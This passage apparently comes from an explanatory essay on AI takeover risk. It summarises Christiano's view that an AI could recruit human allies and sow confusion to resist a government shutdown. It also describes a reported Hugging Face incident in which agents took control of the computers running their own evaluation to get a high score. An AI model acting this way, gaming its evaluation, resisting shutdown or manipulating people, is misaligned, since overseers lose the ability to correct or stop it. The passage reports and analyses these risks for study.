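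People might notice a takeover and still fail to agree on a response. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took drastic action to shut it down, an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether the AI had gone wrong or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had the same difficulty, even though they had far better information. A government fighting an AI might therefore face protests from its citizens, some of whom would sincerely believe they were resisting tyranny.

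Christiano treats the Hugging Face attack as a small-scale preview of a takeover. The agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. According to the introduction to his lectures, the attack differed from a full takeover because the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) predicts that many readers will doubt Christiano's claim that a similar incident with a much more capable AI could snowball until people couldn't recover. It accepts the claim but lists several ways the incident could end better. The AI might get the high score it wanted and lose interest, or decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice while they could still afford to fix the damage. A company might hesitate to fix it if that meant shutting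 down the systems it earned its money from, and the delay would give the AI more time to spread.
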